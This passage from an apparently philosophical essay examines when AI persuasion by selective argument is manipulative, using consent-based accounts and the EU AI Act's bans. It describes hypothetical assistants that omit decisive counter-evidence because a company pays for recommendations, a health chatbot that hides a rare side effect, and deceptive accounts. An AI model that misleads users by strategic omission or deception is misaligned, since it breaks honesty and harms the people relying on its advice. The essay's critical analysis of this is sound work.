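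That last excuse is much weaker for an AI system. As Breakey says, a persuader in a long discussion has eventually had a chance to mention the evidence. A system that has made 37 claims had room to include one for the other side. Its operator could reply that readers have limited patience, but this would justify leaving out minor points, not the one most likely to change someone's mind.

Suppose Priya leaves the shop's website and asks the general-purpose assistant on her phone about the same mattress. It gives her nine true reasons to buy it. She has mentioned her shoulder, but the assistant doesn't tell her that many people with shoulder pain find the mattress too firm. The mattress company has paid the assistant's developer for favourable recommendations. The developer may not care whether the mattress is right for her, so this isn't quite rational manipulation, which requires a sincere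 belief. If anything, it is worse, because the developer can't say that it was trying to lead her to the truth.

The case against this is strong if the standard is possible consent. Breakey proposes a "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it. This is close to Korsgaard's test. If the assistant said, "I have left out the main reason why you might not want this mattress," Priya would ask what it was. She can look elsewhere, but she has no reason to because she doesn't know anything is missing.

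The verdict can depend on what the person expects. Breakey points out that salespeople and politicians have a known duty to argue for one side, so anyone dealing with them can expect this and decide whether to listen. A shop's own assistant is in much the same position if it is clear that it works for the shop, though it still may not lie. The assistant on Priya's phone presents itself as a helper, so it is more like a close friend who sells cars. Breakey treats that case as ambiguous, because you might expect your friend to put your interests before a sale.

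When an AI system argues selectively, disclosing its aim helps more than disclosing that it is an AI. Priya would learn that she is hearing only one side if the system said "The maker of this mattress pays for my recommendations", but not if it said only "I'm an AI". Knowing the aim, she could give actual consent to a sales pitch, whereas before she had agreed only to advice.

The rational consent reading permits more persuasion if the conclusion is correct. Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that encourages vaccination. It doesn't mention a very rare side effect unless someone asks, because many people would overestimate the risk. If a patient has decisive reason to have the vaccine anyway, she arguably has sufficient reason to accept a conversation that leads her to it.

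Breakey gives some good reasons to resist this. A person who has heard only one side can easily lose her belief when she discovers the other, and may then stop trusting whoever kept it from her. She also misses a chance to practise weighing such evidence. Persuaders also tend to overestimate how often they are right. The health service could avoid most of these problems by having the chatbot mention the side effect and explain how rare it is. If the chatbot can do that and still persuade most people, the patient has little reason to accept its leaving the side effect out.

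If thousands of people ask the same chatbot, they may also be less able to correct one another. A patient whose doctor leaves something out may hear it from a friend with a different doctor, but a friend who used the same chatbot is missing the same fact.

### What the European Union forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI influence that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to her or others.

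The article most resembles the possible-consent reading. Subliminal messages and deception are the standard ways of making agreement impossible, and someone who can't make an informed decision can't give or refuse informed consent. But the article's ban depends on what the person would otherwise have decided, which Korsgaard considers irrelevant. The ban doesn't cover a lie that leads someone to do what she would have done anyway.

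The article differs from all three readings because it has a harm condition, whereas each of them can condemn influence that does no harm. The Zurich accounts deceived people, but persuading someone to reconsider teachers' pay is unlikely to harm him significantly. Priya also suffers no significant harm if she buys a mattress that is slightly too firm. Lena's app is more likely to fall under the ban if it repeatedly keeps her from sleep or from other people and her health suffers. Someone would then have to show that the app's technique impaired her decisions and contributed to the harm.

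The article also doesn't require consent, which the actual consent reading would, or make an exception for people who have given it. Consent does appear in the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. They state that the ban should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. Unlike the rational consent reading, the ban doesn't depend on whether the person had sufficient reason to accept the influence, although significant harm to her will often be a reason not to accept it.

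The ban can also be stricter than some consent readings. A company can breach it without aiming to distort anyone's decisions, because an effect on behaviour is enough, whereas Kleingeld's account depends on the principles people act on. Harm to others also counts, so the ban could cover a system that deceives a man into emptying a joint bank account, even if only his wife, who never spoke to the system, is harmed.

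A separate provision, Article 50, requires providers to design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Priya would then know that she is talking to an AI, but not who is paying for its recommendations.
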